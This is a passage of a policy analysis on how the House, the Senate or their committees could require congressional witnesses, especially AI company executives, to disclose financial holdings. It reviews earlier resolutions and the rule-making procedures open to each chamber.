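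Banks's resolution would also have replaced Porter's question with a requirement that witnesses say whether they were fiduciaries of an organisation that had received foreign-government money. This would have strengthened disclosure of foreign influence but weakened disclosure of commercial conflicts. A director of an American AI company that had received no foreign-government money could have testified about AI without mentioning the board seat, unless it appeared on the director's CV.

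Banks looked for Democratic cosponsors, but all 37 members who joined on the first day were Republicans. One was Ted Budd, who later questioned Altman as a senator. LegiList's *Amending the Rules of the House of Representatives to require a witness* (2021) lists 46 cosponsors by December and no action after the resolution went to the Rules Committee. The Lobby's *H.Res. 281* (2021) reports the same outcome for a proposal to have every House witness take a specific oath. The oath would have made the perjury law apply to ordinary policy hearings, but it would not have required witnesses to disclose holdings they weren't asked about.

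More recent proposals address AI executives or House procedure, but not what executives own when they testify. The House Oversight Committee said its inquiry into Altman's investments could lead to laws on conflicts of interest in nonprofits and startups. The Republican attorneys general who wrote to the SEC were worried about state pension funds and small investors, who might come to own OpenAI through index funds, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*.

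In August 2026, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to have the heads of the largest AI companies testify. Their concerns were recent hacking incidents, possible negligence and the need for regulation, according to MLex's *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say* (2026). BPC Action's *Improving Government Operability and Fiscal Responsibility* makes eight recommendations for the next House's rules, which cover scheduling, committees and budgets but not witnesses.

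### How each chamber could act

The House could add a disclosure rule in January 2027, because it adopts its rules at the start of each Congress. The new Congress takes office on 3 January, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). The majority party writes the rules package, and a simple majority can pass it. Members could suggest changes at the House Rules Committee's *Member Day Hearing on Proposed Rules Changes for the 120th Congress* (2026), held on 2 September under a Republican chair. Democrats now have the majority and can choose which suggestions to adopt.

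House members could amend the Truth in Testimony rule, as Porter did, or use a separate order, which is an instruction in the rules package that leaves the standing rules unchanged. The Congressional Research Service notes that separate orders normally last for one Congress. A separate order would suit a trial, because the House would have two years of completed forms to study before deciding whether to make the requirement permanent.

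The new majority's leaders plan to begin with health care, but *Democratic leaders outline agenda after sweeping Congress in midterms* (Reed and Freeman, 2026) also lists corruption among the subjects they want to tackle. A disclosure question would fit that aim and need little floor time. But a package can fail if a few members of a narrow majority object, so leaders may leave out anything that divides their party.

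If the House does nothing, its committees can still add their own disclosure requirements, as long as these don't conflict with House rules. Each committee adopts its rules in a public meeting early in the Congress, publishes them within 60 days of the chair's election, and can amend them later. Enforcement would be weaker than under a House rule, because breaking a committee's own rule usually gives members no grounds to object to a bill on the House floor.

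A chamber-wide rule would be harder to pass in the Senate. The Senate's standing rules continue from one Congress to the next, and ending debate on a change to them takes two thirds of the senators voting. Grassley's 2010 resolution would have needed that much support if opponents had tried to block it. Senate committees can adopt their own rules by majority vote and must publish them by 1 March in the first year of a Congress, so the Commerce Committee could add a disclosure form without a vote of the full Senate. Maria Cantwell, who asked Altman about fusion in writing after the 2025 hearing, would be in line to chair the committee if she is still its senior Democrat.

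A statute could cover both chambers and set its own fines, but it would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A committee chair in either chamber could act much sooner by asking about financial interests in the letter inviting a witness to testify. The letter alone probably wouldn't create a legal duty to disclose, which prosecutors would need to punish a witness for staying silent. Members would still have an answer, or a visible refusal, before the hearing began.
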